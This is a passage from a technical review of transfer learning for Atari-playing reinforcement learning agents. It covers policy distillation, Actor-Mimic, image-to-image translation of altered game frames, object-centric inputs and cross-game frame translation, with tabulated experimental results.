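The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 1.1, the better one gets a probability of 52.5% at τ = 1 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.01. The student needs no rewards, and its targets for a given situation stay fixed, whereas a DQN learns from its own changing estimates.

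The two groups differed on who plays in the second step. Rusu and colleagues let the expert play, with 5% of its actions chosen at random for variety. Parisotto and colleagues let the student play and used the expert only to supply the right answers. A student that learns only from an expert's games rarely sees the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it may not learn to recover from them. According to Parisotto and colleagues' analysis, the student's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the game if the student plays, and at most with the square of the length if only the expert does.

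The two methods also differ in how they handle each game's set of actions. Rusu and colleagues give each game its own output layers and use a label to select the right ones. Actor-Mimic has one output for each of the 18 joystick actions and ignores those that the current game does not use. Other variants change the student's input. For example, Sobol and colleagues combine distillation with frames translated from another game.

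### Why the student does not copy the values themselves

Games score on very different scales, which complicates the simpler approach of skipping the softmax and training the student to reproduce the experts' values by minimising the squared differences. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that a point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600.

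DQN clips every reward to +1 or −1, which removes only part of the difference in value scale between games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that values also depend on how often rewards come. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average value is about 0.5 in a game that gives a point every 200 decisions and about 50 in one that gives a point every two decisions.

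The table shows a student that has to choose between left and right in two such games.

| | Game A, rare rewards | Game B, frequent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's values (left, right) | 0.50, 0.60 | 50, 60 |
| Student's values (left, right) | 0.56, 0.55 | 55, 65 |
| Student's choice | Left, wrong | Right, correct |
| Squared error | 0.0061 | 50 |
| Error in the probability of right, expert's τ = 1 | 0.027 | 0 |
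| Error in the probability of right, expert's τ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

The squared error is about 8,200 times larger in Game B, although the student already plays Game B correctly. Training would therefore go almost entirely toward reducing the error in Game B and leave the mistake in Game A uncorrected. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the imbalance is especially bad in the lower layers of a network, where doubling the size of the targets quadruples the size of the updates.

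With probabilities, the correction to each output is proportional to the difference between the student's probability and the expert's, and that difference can't exceed 1 in any game. In the example, nearly all of the correction now goes to Game A. The temperature still matters, because at τ = 1 the expert's probabilities for left and right in Game A are nearly equal, even though its value for right is 20% higher. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures between 0.001 and 1 and chose 0.01, while Parisotto and colleagues used 1.

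Copying values can fail even with a single game, where differences in scale between games can't be the cause. In Breakout, Rusu and colleagues' student reached 34% of its teacher's score when it copied the values, 78% when it copied only the teacher's best action, and 95% when it copied softmax probabilities. They attribute this to the best action's value often being only slightly higher than the others, a difference that hardly affects the squared error. The choice of what to copy made little difference in Pong and Freeway, where all three students reached at least 94% of their teacher's score.

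There is strong evidence that scale is also a problem when a network learns many games directly from rewards. Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games without any experts and kept rescaling each game's values to a similar size. The network's median score was 111% of human level, compared with 60% without the rescaling. When they trained on the original rewards instead of clipped ones, the median was 107% with rescaling and 0.3% without. Distillation is therefore one way to avoid the problem of scale, but a network can also learn many games without distillation.

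### The two losses in Actor-Mimic

Actor-Mimic's main loss measures how far the student's policy is from the expert's. For a situation s in source game i, it is

L_policy = −Σ π_E(a|s) log π_S(a|s),

where the sum runs over the game's actions, π_E is the expert's probability for an action and π_S is the student's. (The published equation omits the minus sign.) The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

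Parisotto and colleagues also tried a second loss, called feature regression:

L_feature = ‖ f_i(h_S(s)) − h_E(s) ‖².

Here h_S and h_E are the outputs of the last hidden layer in the student and the expert. Each source game i has its own learned mapping f_i. If f_i can reconstruct the expert's features perfectly from the student's, the student's features must contain all the information in the expert's. The full loss is L_policy + β L_feature, with β = 0.01 in the transfer experiments.

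This second loss is meant to preserve information that the expert computes but that its choice of action does not reveal. That information might help in another game, though it might also be specific to the first one.

### How many games one network can hold

Parisotto and colleagues distilled eight experts into a student with the same architecture as a single expert, using only the policy loss. The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the expert's. The first column uses average scores over the last ten tests, and the second uses the best score in any test.

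| Game | Average of last ten tests | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288% | 108% |
| Breakout | 127% | 98% |
| Enduro | 109% | 85% |
| Boxing | 94% | 93% |
| Pong | 78% | 93% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 64% |
| Crazy Climber | 59% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 24% |

The geometric mean of the first column is 87%, so one network can hold most of what eight experts learned. The student needed about 5 million frames per game to settle, whereas the experts had trained for up to 50 million. The scores above 100% mostly reflect unstable experts. For example, the Atlantis expert once scored 541,000 but averaged only 57,279 in its last ten tests. Atlantis is also the only game in which the student's best score beat its expert's.

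Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the student did badly in Seaquest because the expert was poor and therefore hard to imitate. Rusu and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their ten-game student reached 155% of its teacher's score in Seaquest even though that teacher was also weak. Their student was larger than Actor-Mimic's, had separate output layers and was trained at a much lower temperature, any of which could account for the difference.

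That student averaged 89% of its teachers' scores over its ten games. A smaller student trained on three games reached 117%, while a DQN trained on the same three games at once reached 84%. A DQN trained on ten games at once did no better than chance in most of them. Distillation clearly worked better than the DQN of 2015 for putting several games into one network.

It is less clear that the games shared anything inside that network. Rusu and colleagues also distilled each of the ten games separately into a network of about 113,000 weights, 7% of the size of its teacher. These small networks averaged 102% of their teachers' scores. Ten of them would have 1.1 million weights in total. The ten-game student scored lower but had 6.8 million weights, which left plenty of room to keep the games apart. When Rusu and colleagues plotted the activity in its last shared layer, situations still grouped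 by game.

Scores above 100% also don't show that one game helped another. In Q\*bert, the three-game student reached 150% of its teacher's score, but a student that learned only Q\*bert reached 155%. Rusu and colleagues attribute such gains to regularisation, meaning the student learns a smoother version of the policy without some of the teacher's errors.

### Actor-Mimic on seven new games

For the transfer experiments, Parisotto and colleagues distilled 13 source games into a much larger student. They removed its output layer, started a DQN from the remaining weights, and trained it on a target game for 10 million frames. The agent trained from scratch used the same large network but started with random weights. In the table, "policy" means a student distilled with the policy loss alone, and "both" means one distilled with the policy loss and feature regression.

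| Target game | 3 million frames: scratch | Policy | Both | 10 million frames: scratch | Policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29 | 216 | 154 | 259 | 311 | 226 |
| Star Gunner | 928 | 978 | 18,111 | 45,322 | 53,642 | 56,839 |
| Video Pinball | 6,780 | 95,949 | 21,341 | 11,893 | 123,337 | 26,379 |
| Krull | 6,576 | 6,838 | 7,008 | 6,005 | 7,835 | 6,923 |
| Road Runner | 16,263 | 19,483 | 18,074 | 31,647 | 31,416 | 23,342 |
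| Gopher | 1,360 | 1,362 | 919 | 1,539 | 1,142 | 982 |
| Robotank | 9.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 23.3 |

Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball show large gains. In Breakout, the agent trained from scratch took 7 million frames to pass the score that the policy-distilled agent reached at 3 million. In Star Gunner, the agent with feature regression scored 36,070 at 5 million frames, compared with 4,000 for the agent with the policy loss alone and 1,508 for the agent trained from scratch. But feature regression made results much worse in Video Pinball, so it does not reliably help.

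Averaging each agent's ten published scores gives a rough version of the area-based transfer score. With the policy loss alone, it ranges from 70% in Robotank to 959% in Video Pinball, with a median of 122%. With both losses, the median is 117%. The typical gain is therefore not much larger than with progressive networks, which had a median of 116% on Atari with three source games. The scores have no error bars and fluctuate. In Video Pinball, the policy-distilled agent scored 143,729 at 4 million frames and 34,908 at 9 million.

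The gains are small compared with the amount of source training. Parisotto and colleagues estimate that distillation saved up to about 5 million frames in each of the three best games. Distilling 13 games took 52 million frames, so even at that rate it would take 11 target games to save as many frames as distillation used, not counting those used to train the experts.

### Explanations for the good and bad results

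Parisotto and colleagues think Breakout and Video Pinball gained because Pong was among the source games. All three involve hitting a ball with some kind of paddle, so a network that can already find the ball in Pong should have a head start. They did not test this by leaving Pong out of the source games.

They explain the weak result in Krull by a trap in the game. Krull consists of several minigames, and in one of them an agent can score highly by jumping around almost at random in a spider's web. Every DQN learned to lose a life in the first minigame, go to the web, and jump in a corner until the spider ended the attempt. Earlier experience helps little if every agent ends up with the same strategy.

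Robotank is the clearest case of negative transfer. It was the only first-person 3D game in the set, and Parisotto and colleagues suggest that it was too different from the source games for pretraining to provide useful knowledge. This would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the distilled agents finished about a third below the agent trained from scratch. The distilled weights must have somehow made learning harder. Both distilled agents were still slightly ahead at 3 million frames, so the transfer would have looked positive if training had stopped there.

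The distilled agents also lost an early lead in Road Runner. At 2 million frames they scored 5,119 and 6,659, against 988 for the agent trained from scratch, but by 4 million frames both had fallen behind it. In Gopher, they led at 1 million frames and finished lower, although the scores of the agent trained from scratch vary so much that the final gap is hard to interpret. Parisotto and colleagues offer no specific explanation for either game.

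They also found that training the student for too long on the source games hurt transfer, and they suspected overfitting, so they stopped after 4 million frames per game. This is strong evidence that a student can play the source games well without being a good starting point for new ones. A student meant only to store its experts' skills should train until it matches them, but stopping earlier was better for transfer.

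*Attend, Adapt and Transfer (2015)* criticises fine-tuning the student because this method has no way to avoid negative transfer. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Parisotto and colleagues compared the distilled agents only with agents that started from random weights. Copying the weights of one well-chosen expert might have produced equally large gains.

### Transfer with and without distillation

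Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison with Breakout, Carnival, Pong, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. They trained a Rainbow agent on each source game, stopped training early, and distilled the agents into one network with Actor-Mimic's losses, a step they call consolidation. A new Rainbow agent then started from the consolidated weights and learned a target game.

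Agents that started this way learned faster at first in most games, but it usually made no difference whether the consolidated network had learned one source game or four. In Breakout, only Video Pinball mattered as a source game, and three different sets that included it led to the same score. The average benefit in Breakout still grew almost linearly with the number of source games. If the sets were drawn evenly from the four other games, the chance of including Video Pinball would rise in proportion to the size of the set, which alone would produce a linear trend.

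This result also counts against the idea that Pong was responsible for Actor-Mimic's success in Breakout. Pong was also one of Guillet and colleagues' source games, and it had no significant effect. However, their agents and networks differed from Actor-Mimic's, and Video Pinball could not have helped Actor-Mimic because it was a target game there.

Guillet and colleagues then cut the distillation to a third of its usual length. The consolidated network reached only about 75% of the Video Pinball expert's score, instead of about 105%, but the Breakout agent that started from it did just as well as before. Transfer therefore did not require the network to play the source game well. They conclude that the consolidated network helps because it is a good starting point for training.

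To see what happens without distillation, they copied between one and five layers directly from a Video Pinball agent:

- In Breakout, the convolutional layers alone had no effect. Copying four or all five layers kept the agent from getting stuck and greatly improved its final score.
- In Space Invaders, the first two layers helped and the later ones hurt.
- In Carnival, the first three layers made no difference, while copying four or five made the earliest part of training worse.

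The Breakout result is the most important for judging distillation, because the large benefit from Video Pinball also appears when no distillation takes place.

Guillet and colleagues nevertheless argue that consolidation has the advantage of filtering out negative transfer. They observed both positive and negative transfer when copying layers directly, but adding more games to the consolidated network did not make its results worse. They conjecture that a consolidated network helps about as much as its best source game would alone.

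Such a filter would be useful because an experimenter could combine all available players without knowing which one suits the target. But the reported direct transfers all start from Video Pinball. A proper test would distil together players from two source games, one that helps the target and one that hurts it. Actor-Mimic's losses in Robotank also show that such a filter can fail, even with 13 source games.

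### Other ways to use several trained networks

Guillet and colleagues also tried giving a new agent access to the consolidated features without copying any weights, by connecting the consolidated network's last feature layer to the new agent's output layer. The agent made almost no use of the connection, even when it was learning one of the games the consolidated network had already learned.

Connections at every layer seem to work better. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) combines them with distillation. A new column learns each game with connections to a stored network. The method then distils the column into the stored network, with a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier games. The table shows scores on a new Atari game as a percentage of the score from training from scratch.

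| Earlier games | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored network, fresh column for each game | 127 | 129 | 125 | 129 | 128 |
| Stored network, same column throughout | 131 | 127 | 114 | 106 | 101 |
| Fine-tuning one network | 117 | 125 | 117 | 105 | 98 |

The benefit lasted with a fresh column, but four additional source games did not increase it. When Schwarz and colleagues kept training the same column, the benefit almost disappeared, even though the distilled network was still available. Fresh random weights were therefore needed for lasting transfer, while distillation kept the earlier games in a network of fixed size. Ahn and colleagues similarly reset a network for each task and then distil what it has learned.

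*Knowledge Flow* (Liu, Peng and Schwing, 2019) uses teachers only while the student trains on the target game. Each layer of the student combines its own output with transformed outputs from the teachers, and a growing penalty reduces the teachers' share to zero by the end of training. In six games, students with two teachers from other games scored higher than agents trained from scratch, whereas agents fine-tuned from one game scored lower than those trained from scratch in five of the six. The comparison somewhat favours Knowledge Flow, because it had two source games and fine-tuning had one.

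Some of these results are hard to explain as transferred knowledge. A student scored 32,103 in Seaquest with teachers from Chopper Command and Space Invaders, but only 1,873 when a Seaquest expert replaced the Space Invaders teacher. As a control, Liu and colleagues tried teachers with random weights, which led to a score of 15,934 in Hero, compared with 30,928 for trained teachers. However, A3C without teachers had a published score of 28,766, so the difference may be largely due to harm from the random teachers.

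### Storage or transfer

Developers of large language models now use distillation mainly to store skills that other models have already learned. They train a separate expert in each domain and distil the experts into one model. This student practises on text it generates itself, just as Actor-Mimic's student practises on games it plays itself. *MOPD* (2026) reports that this method closed 91–95% of the gap between student and expert in every domain. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose training includes this method.

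The most favourable recent result for transfer comes from browser games. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distilled hand-written players for two or three games into a model that handles both images and text. Without training on the new games, the model completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts at GeoDash and 24 of 30 at Doodle Jump. The other methods compared completed it in at most 19 and 12 attempts respectively, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

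Yi and colleagues found that teachers can interfere with each other, as when one source game requires the player to steer towards platforms and another requires steering away from similar-looking blocks. Their method gives less weight to teachers that conflict with the others. Guillet and colleagues had looked for similar interference between their five Atari games and found too little to matter. The browser result shows that how teachers are combined can affect transfer, but the model also had general knowledge from earlier training and read instructions for each game, whereas an Atari network that starts with random weights has neither.

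Distillation works well for storing several Atari games in one network, but there is little evidence that it creates transfer of its own. Transfer from Video Pinball helped on Breakout with or without distillation, and adding more source games usually did not increase the gain. If Guillet and colleagues are right about filtering, the main advantage of distillation for transfer may be that the experimenter can distill many players instead of having to pick the right one.

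## When only the picture changes

An agent that moves from Pong to Breakout faces a new picture, new rules and new rewards at once, so if transfer fails, experimenters can't tell which change caused it. They can isolate the effect of the picture by keeping the rules and rewards the same and changing only what appears on the screen. The best moves stay the same, so an agent that ignored the change would score as well as before.

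Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, did this with Breakout. They made four altered versions:

- a rectangle the size of a brick at a fixed place in the background
- a square that moves between three places, changing every 1,000 steps
- green lines of different sizes in the background
- diagonal lines on the left side of the screen

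These shapes have no effect on the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and they would hardly trouble a person who can play Breakout.

Gamrian and Goldberg trained an A3C agent on the original game. Its network had four convolutional layers followed by an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one frame to the next. The agent scored 302 points after 43 million frames. Without further training, it scored 2 points on the version with the green lines and 0 on each of the other three altered versions.

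### Fine-tuning did not repair the agent

They then trained agents on each altered version for 60 million frames, comparing training from scratch with four ways of reusing the trained network:

- copy every layer and continue training all of them
- copy the convolutional layers and the LSTM, start with random output layers, and train everything
- copy every layer, freeze the first three convolutional layers, and train the rest
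- copy and freeze the first three convolutional layers, and start the rest from random weights

None of the four beat training from scratch on any version. At best they needed about as many frames, and sometimes they learned more slowly. Gamrian and Goldberg single out the rectangle as an example of how much a simple shape can harm a trained agent.

Gamrian and Goldberg attribute this to overfitting and write that it agrees with earlier results on altered versions of Pong, but it agrees only partly. In the Pong experiments of Rusu and colleagues, frozen layers also did badly, though full fine-tuning helped. Those results came from the best runs of a search over settings, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg list one set of settings. Their result shows that fine-tuning can fail after a tiny visual change, but better settings might have made it work.

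Surprisingly, a network that already plays Breakout was a worse starting point than random weights. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a trained agent strongly favours certain moves. If the new shape makes those moves wrong, the agent scores nothing and rarely tries anything else, while an untrained agent moves at random and occasionally hits the ball.

### Why a harmless shape changes the agent's moves

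The only feedback the network received in training was the score, which does not indicate which pixels matter. The background of the original game never contains a rectangle or a diagonal line, so a network that ignores such shapes would get the same score as one that reacts wildly to them, and training would not favour the network that ignores them.

Suppose a unit in one of the later layers computes

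y = Σ w(p) x(p) + b,

where x(p) is the output of some filter at position p on the screen. Training changes each weight w(p) in proportion to x(p). If the filter's output at that position was zero in every training frame, w(p) never changed and still has its random initial value. A new shape at p makes x(p) positive and shifts the unit's output by w(p) x(p), an amount that training never had a chance to correct. The convolutional filters offer no protection, because one that detects bricks will also respond to a rectangle the size of a brick.

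A moderate shift in the network's outputs can reverse its decision. If the output for moving right is 2 points higher than the output for moving left, a softmax over those two actions gives right a probability of 88%. If the shape adds 3 points to the output for left, the probability of right falls to 27%. The error repeats because the shape is on the screen in every frame, and the LSTM can also carry it forward.

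Gamrian and Goldberg noticed that their agent tended to aim the ball at the right-hand corner, to open a hole and get the ball above the bricks. They suspect that a rectangle on the right of the screen prevented this. Since the rectangle can't stop the ball, it must have affected how the network processed the image, perhaps by resembling a brick that never breaks.

### Translating the picture back

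If the old policy is still correct and only its input has changed, one solution is to keep the policy and change the input back. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network to turn each altered frame into the matching frame of the original game, then gave the translated frames to the old agent.

This would be simple with matching pairs of frames, but an agent playing two versions of a game doesn't produce them. The researchers therefore used UNIT, which needs only a set of unpaired images from each version. *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) introduced the method.

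UNIT has an encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator D for each version. The encoder compresses a frame into a code, and the generator turns a code back into a frame. The method assumes that two matching frames have the same code, which would describe the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks but not the style of the picture. To encourage this, the two encoders share their last layers and the two generators share their first. To translate an altered frame t, the encoder for altered frames computes its code, and the generator for original frames draws the picture:

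translation = G_orig( E_alt(t) ).

Training combines three main losses, shown here for one direction:

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖ t − G_alt(E_alt(t)) ‖ | The code must contain enough to redraw the frame |
| Adversarial | log D_orig(s) + log(1 − D_orig(G_orig(E_alt(t)))) | The translation must look like a real original frame s |
| Cycle consistency | ‖ t − G_alt(E_orig(G_orig(E_alt(t)))) ‖ | Translating there and back must return the same frame |

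The discriminator is trained to distinguish real frames from translated ones, which raises the adversarial loss, while the encoders and generators are trained to lower it. Another term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The default weights are 100 for reconstruction and cycle consistency, 10 for the adversarial loss and 0.1 for the last term.

The losses have to work together because, as Liu and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many ways to match two unpaired sets of images. A translator could satisfy the adversarial loss by producing convincing Breakout frames with the ball in the wrong place. The cycle loss makes it harder to discard the ball's position, which is needed to reconstruct the original frame. But a translator that mirrored every frame, then mirrored it again when translating back, would also satisfy the cycle loss, and the agent would move the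 wrong way. The shared layers make such solutions less likely but don't rule them out.

Gamrian and Goldberg collected the images by having an untrained agent play each version until its average score reached 1 point, so that some frames had missing bricks. The rectangle version needed 40,000 images and the others 100,000 each. Every 1,000 training steps, they had the old agent play with the current translator and used its score to judge the translation. They call the method zero-shot because the policy never trains on the altered game, but the translator does, and choosing a good translator requires playing that game and seeing the score.

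### How much of the score came back

| Version of Breakout | Old agent alone | Old agent with translation | Frames used to train the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 0 | 362 | 260,000 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 384,000 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 | 288,000 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 330 | 383,000 |

Translation restored the agent's original level in all four versions. The frame counts appear to include repeated use of the same images, but are still less than 1% of the 43 million frames the agent needed to learn the original game. This is strong evidence that the policy still worked and only the changed input caused the failure. The scores don't show which version was hardest, because each comes from a single test game and training stopped once the agent reached 300 points.

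The translators made mistakes that a person would not, such as drawing bricks that the player had already destroyed and sometimes putting the ball in the wrong place. When a green line covered the ball, the translators tended to remove both. The ball is only a few pixels in size, so losing it barely raises the reconstruction loss, although it is the most important object in the game. More training reduced these errors in some versions.

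The choice of translation method also mattered. With the rectangle, UNIT reached 399 points, while CycleGAN, which relies on cycle consistency without a shared code, reached only 26. Gamrian and Goldberg credit UNIT's shared layers, which should help when two sets of images look alike. But CycleGAN did better than UNIT with the moving square, 360 to 300, and the rectangle was the easiest alteration for UNIT. With so few runs, some of these differences may be luck. Each score is also the best from many checkpoints, which favours a method whose results fluctuate.

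For a harder test, the 2019 version of the paper used Road Fighter, a driving game from outside the Atari collection. An agent learned the first level and then played later levels through a translator. With UNIT as the translator, it scored 5,750 on level 2, 5,350 on level 3 and 2,300 on level 4. With CycleGAN, it scored 6,000, 3,200 and 2,700. Gamrian and Goldberg report that flaws in the generated images limited the agent's performance. A new level can also change the road and the traffic, and then the old policy would need more training even if the translation were perfect.

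They therefore used the translated agent as an imperfect teacher. They recorded its games on the new level, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained an agent to imitate them while it also learned from the game's own rewards. This sped up learning on each of the later levels. The final agent also plays without the translator, whose errors would recur in every game, and it can correct errors from the demonstrations through later practice. Sobol and colleagues attempted the harder task of translating between entirely different games.

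### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

A translator has to be trained anew for every alteration. Recent work tries to prevent the problem by removing irrelevant detail before the agent learns its first game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, located the objects in each frame and blacked out everything else. They trained PPO agents on several kinds of input:

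- Object masks keep the objects' own appearance and remove the background.
- Binary masks replace each object with a white box.
- Planes use a separate black-and-white image for each type of object.

All agents trained for 40 million frames on the original games. The table shows their scores before and after a visual change, with no further training.

| Game and change | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
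|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Boxing, recoloured boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| River Raid, second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |

Binary masks almost eliminated the damage from recolouring without lowering scores on the original games. Object masks, which remove the background but keep the objects' colours, were nearly enough in River Raid. In Breakout and Boxing, agents using them still lost a good deal of their score, apparently because of those colours. Even the pixel agent's score did not fall when all the bricks in Breakout turned red.

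Binary masks are almost certain to succeed if the object detector works. A box has no colour, so a recoloured frame produces the same mask as the original, and the agent can't tell them apart. But a visual change can still cause failure by confusing the detector. In Amidar, the plane-based agent's performance collapsed when the enemies became pigs, probably because the detector assigned pigs to a different plane, while the pixel agent's performance barely changed.

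An object-based agent can also receive a list of coordinates instead of an image, but this introduces a new weakness. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, shifted the whole picture by trimming its empty border. Pixel agents lost 88% of their performance, and agents with coordinates measured from the corner of the screen lost 44% or 50%, depending on the network. The remedy was to measure every position from the player's own. If the picture moves by d, an object at position q and a player at position r move to q + d and r + d, and

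(q + d) − (r + d) = q − r,

so the input stays the same. Agents with these relative coordinates lost at most 5%.

Their advantage almost disappeared on a broader set of alterations from HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, some with changed rules. The pixel agent lost 7% and the best agent with relative coordinates lost 4%, while agents with ordinary coordinates lost 30% or 62%. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a collapse in a few games may not show up in them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, likewise found that object-based agents withstood colour changes but still did badly after most gameplay changes.

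Ordinary pixel agents are still fragile. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games in an easily edited form and found that swapping the drawings of objects was enough to break PPO agents in several games. They suggest randomly varying colours and shapes during training, which would address the cause directly because an agent that relied on a particular colour would lose points.

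Object-based inputs still depend on information that a player looking at the screen doesn't have. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions from the console's memory and assume that the detector makes no mistakes. Outside Atari, *SegDAC* (2025) used a pretrained segmentation model to get object masks from the image, and beat earlier methods by 88% under the most severe visual changes. Such a model may have more trouble finding an Atari ball that is only a few pixels wide.

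## Translating one game's frames into another's

Gamrian and Goldberg's translators often added or removed bricks, but the old Breakout agent still scored well because the rules of the game had not changed. Translation between two different games is a harder test. Even if every Breakout frame becomes a sensible Pong frame, the ball still moves differently, points are earned differently, and the joystick moves do not correspond. If the agent still learns much faster, the difference in appearance was probably the main obstacle to transfer.

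Sobol and colleagues tried translating frames between games in 2018, using five games. In Breakout, Pong and Tennis the player hits a ball, and in Assault and Demon Attack the player shoots at targets from a spaceship. Pairing the games within each group gave four pairs and eight directions of transfer. They looked for other suitable pairs among the Atari games and found none.

### Preparing the frames

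Translating the raw images proved too difficult, so Sobol and colleagues simplified every frame in four steps:

1. They rotated the frame if necessary, so that the main movement was horizontal. Pong needed a turn of 90 degrees to match Breakout and Tennis.
2. They subtracted the median pixel value, taken either at each position or over the whole image, and applied a threshold. This left white objects on a black background.
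3. They enlarged the white areas with an operation called dilation, because a ball or bullet can be only one or two pixels wide.
4. They made three copies of the result, blurred two of them by different amounts, and used the three as the channels of one image.

Dilation addresses the vanishing ball that Gamrian and Goldberg encountered. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers 0.06% of an 84 by 84 image. If dilation adds two pixels on every side, the ball covers 0.5%, so a translator that loses it makes a much larger error.

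These steps already remove much of the visual difference between the games. A rotated Pong frame with white objects on black looks rather like a Breakout frame without the bricks, so an agent trained on such frames might transfer better even without a translator.

### Training the translator

The translator was UNIT, the method Gamrian and Goldberg also used, with one addition. With UNIT's own losses, Sobol and colleagues ran into mode collapse, in which a network produces nearly the same picture for many different inputs. They added a gradient penalty to the training of the discriminator:

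L_GP = E[ ( ‖∇D(x̂)‖² − 1 )² ], with x̂ = ε s + (1 − ε) G⁻¹(t).

Here s is a real source frame, t is a target frame, and G⁻¹ translates target frames into source frames. The number ε is random between 0 and 1, so x̂ is a blend of a real frame and a translated one. The penalty is zero when the discriminator's output D changes at a rate of 1 as x̂ changes. It keeps D from jumping between "real" and "translated", so a small improvement in a translated frame produces a small improvement in its rating, which the translator can learn from. A matching penalty applies to the opposite direction, in which G translates source frames into target frames.

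The training images came from an untrained agent, which only had to stay in the game long enough to reach varied situations. The translator received no rewards and no record of the agent's moves, so it learned how the games look but not what the player should do. Sobol and colleagues stopped its training by hand once the translations looked adequate. In their examples, the balls, paddles, ships and enemies appear in corresponding places.

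However, some objects in one game, such as the opponent in Pong, have no counterpart in Breakout. UNIT's cycle loss penalises a translator if it fails to restore the opponent after translating a Pong frame into a Breakout frame and back. But a realistic Breakout frame has no obvious place to store the opponent's position.

### Three ways to use the translated frames

Sobol and colleagues tested three methods, all with A3C agents:

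- **Data transfer by pretraining.** The agent plays the source game but sees each frame translated into the style of the target game. It receives the source game's rewards. After it has learned this imitation of the target game, it continues training on the real one.
- **Continuous data transfer.** The agent trains on translated source frames and real target frames throughout. Of 16 parallel copies of the agent, 12 play the translated source game and 4 play the target game. The idea is that a mixture may prevent overfitting to either game.
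- **Distillation.** A trained source player receives target frames translated into the style of its own game. A new network learns to reproduce its choices from the untranslated target frames. The experimenters then copy the new network's convolutional layers into an agent that trains on the target game.

The third method could instead keep the translator and fine-tune the source player behind it, but the translator is large and would take up most of the computing time, whereas distillation leaves an agent of ordinary size. Copying only the distilled network's convolutional layers worked better than copying all of its layers, so the source player's choices of action were apparently less useful than the visual features.

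For pretraining and continuous transfer, Sobol and colleagues matched the two games' actions by hand, so they describe their results as an upper bound. They suggest that an experimenter could instead try every possible mapping and keep the best. Testing each mapping means training an agent, which might be feasible for the 24 orderings of Breakout's four actions but not for the about 6.4 quadrillion orderings of 18 joystick actions.

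### Results in eight directions

The table gives their subjective ratings, from 1 (a better or earlier final score) through 2 (faster learning at almost every level) to 3 (an early lead that disappeared). A dash means no success. A star marks agents that played clearly better than chance before any training on the target game. Only training on the target game counts.

| Source → target | Pretraining | Continuous transfer | Distillation |
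|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout → Pong | 2* | – | – |
| Pong → Breakout | 2* | 2 | – |
| Tennis → Pong | 3 | – | – |
| Tennis → Breakout | – | – | – |
| Breakout → Tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pong → Tennis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assault → Demon Attack | 1 or 2 | – | – |
| Demon Attack → Assault | 2 | – | 2 |

Pretraining helped in seven transfer directions, although its advantage disappeared in one of them. The other two methods each failed in five. Sobol and colleagues conclude that only pretraining consistently beat training from scratch, and say their methods "almost work".

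Transfer helped in Tennis with every method and both source games, perhaps because Tennis is so hard to learn from scratch. Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018), in *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, explain that the computer opponent is strong, so an agent can hit the ball many times without winning a point. The players also change sides during a match, and the agent has to work out which one it controls. An agent that already moves towards the ball has a large advantage, even if it knows little else. Similarly, in Sabatelli and Geurts's experiment in Catch, the agent learned from rare rewards only with transfer.

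Tennis gave the worst results as a source game. Carr and colleagues note that many deep learning agents play it only moderately well, so Sobol and colleagues' Tennis agent may have had little skill to transfer.

It is unclear how much the translator contributed to these gains, because the comparison was with training from scratch, not with an agent pretrained on untranslated source frames. Matic later found that copying a Pong network's weights, without any translation, more than doubled the Breakout score after 2 million steps. An early lead in Breakout after training on translated Pong could have the same cause.

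### Speed, goals and overfitting

Sobol and colleagues proposed three explanations for the limited success and tested each of them by changing the source training.

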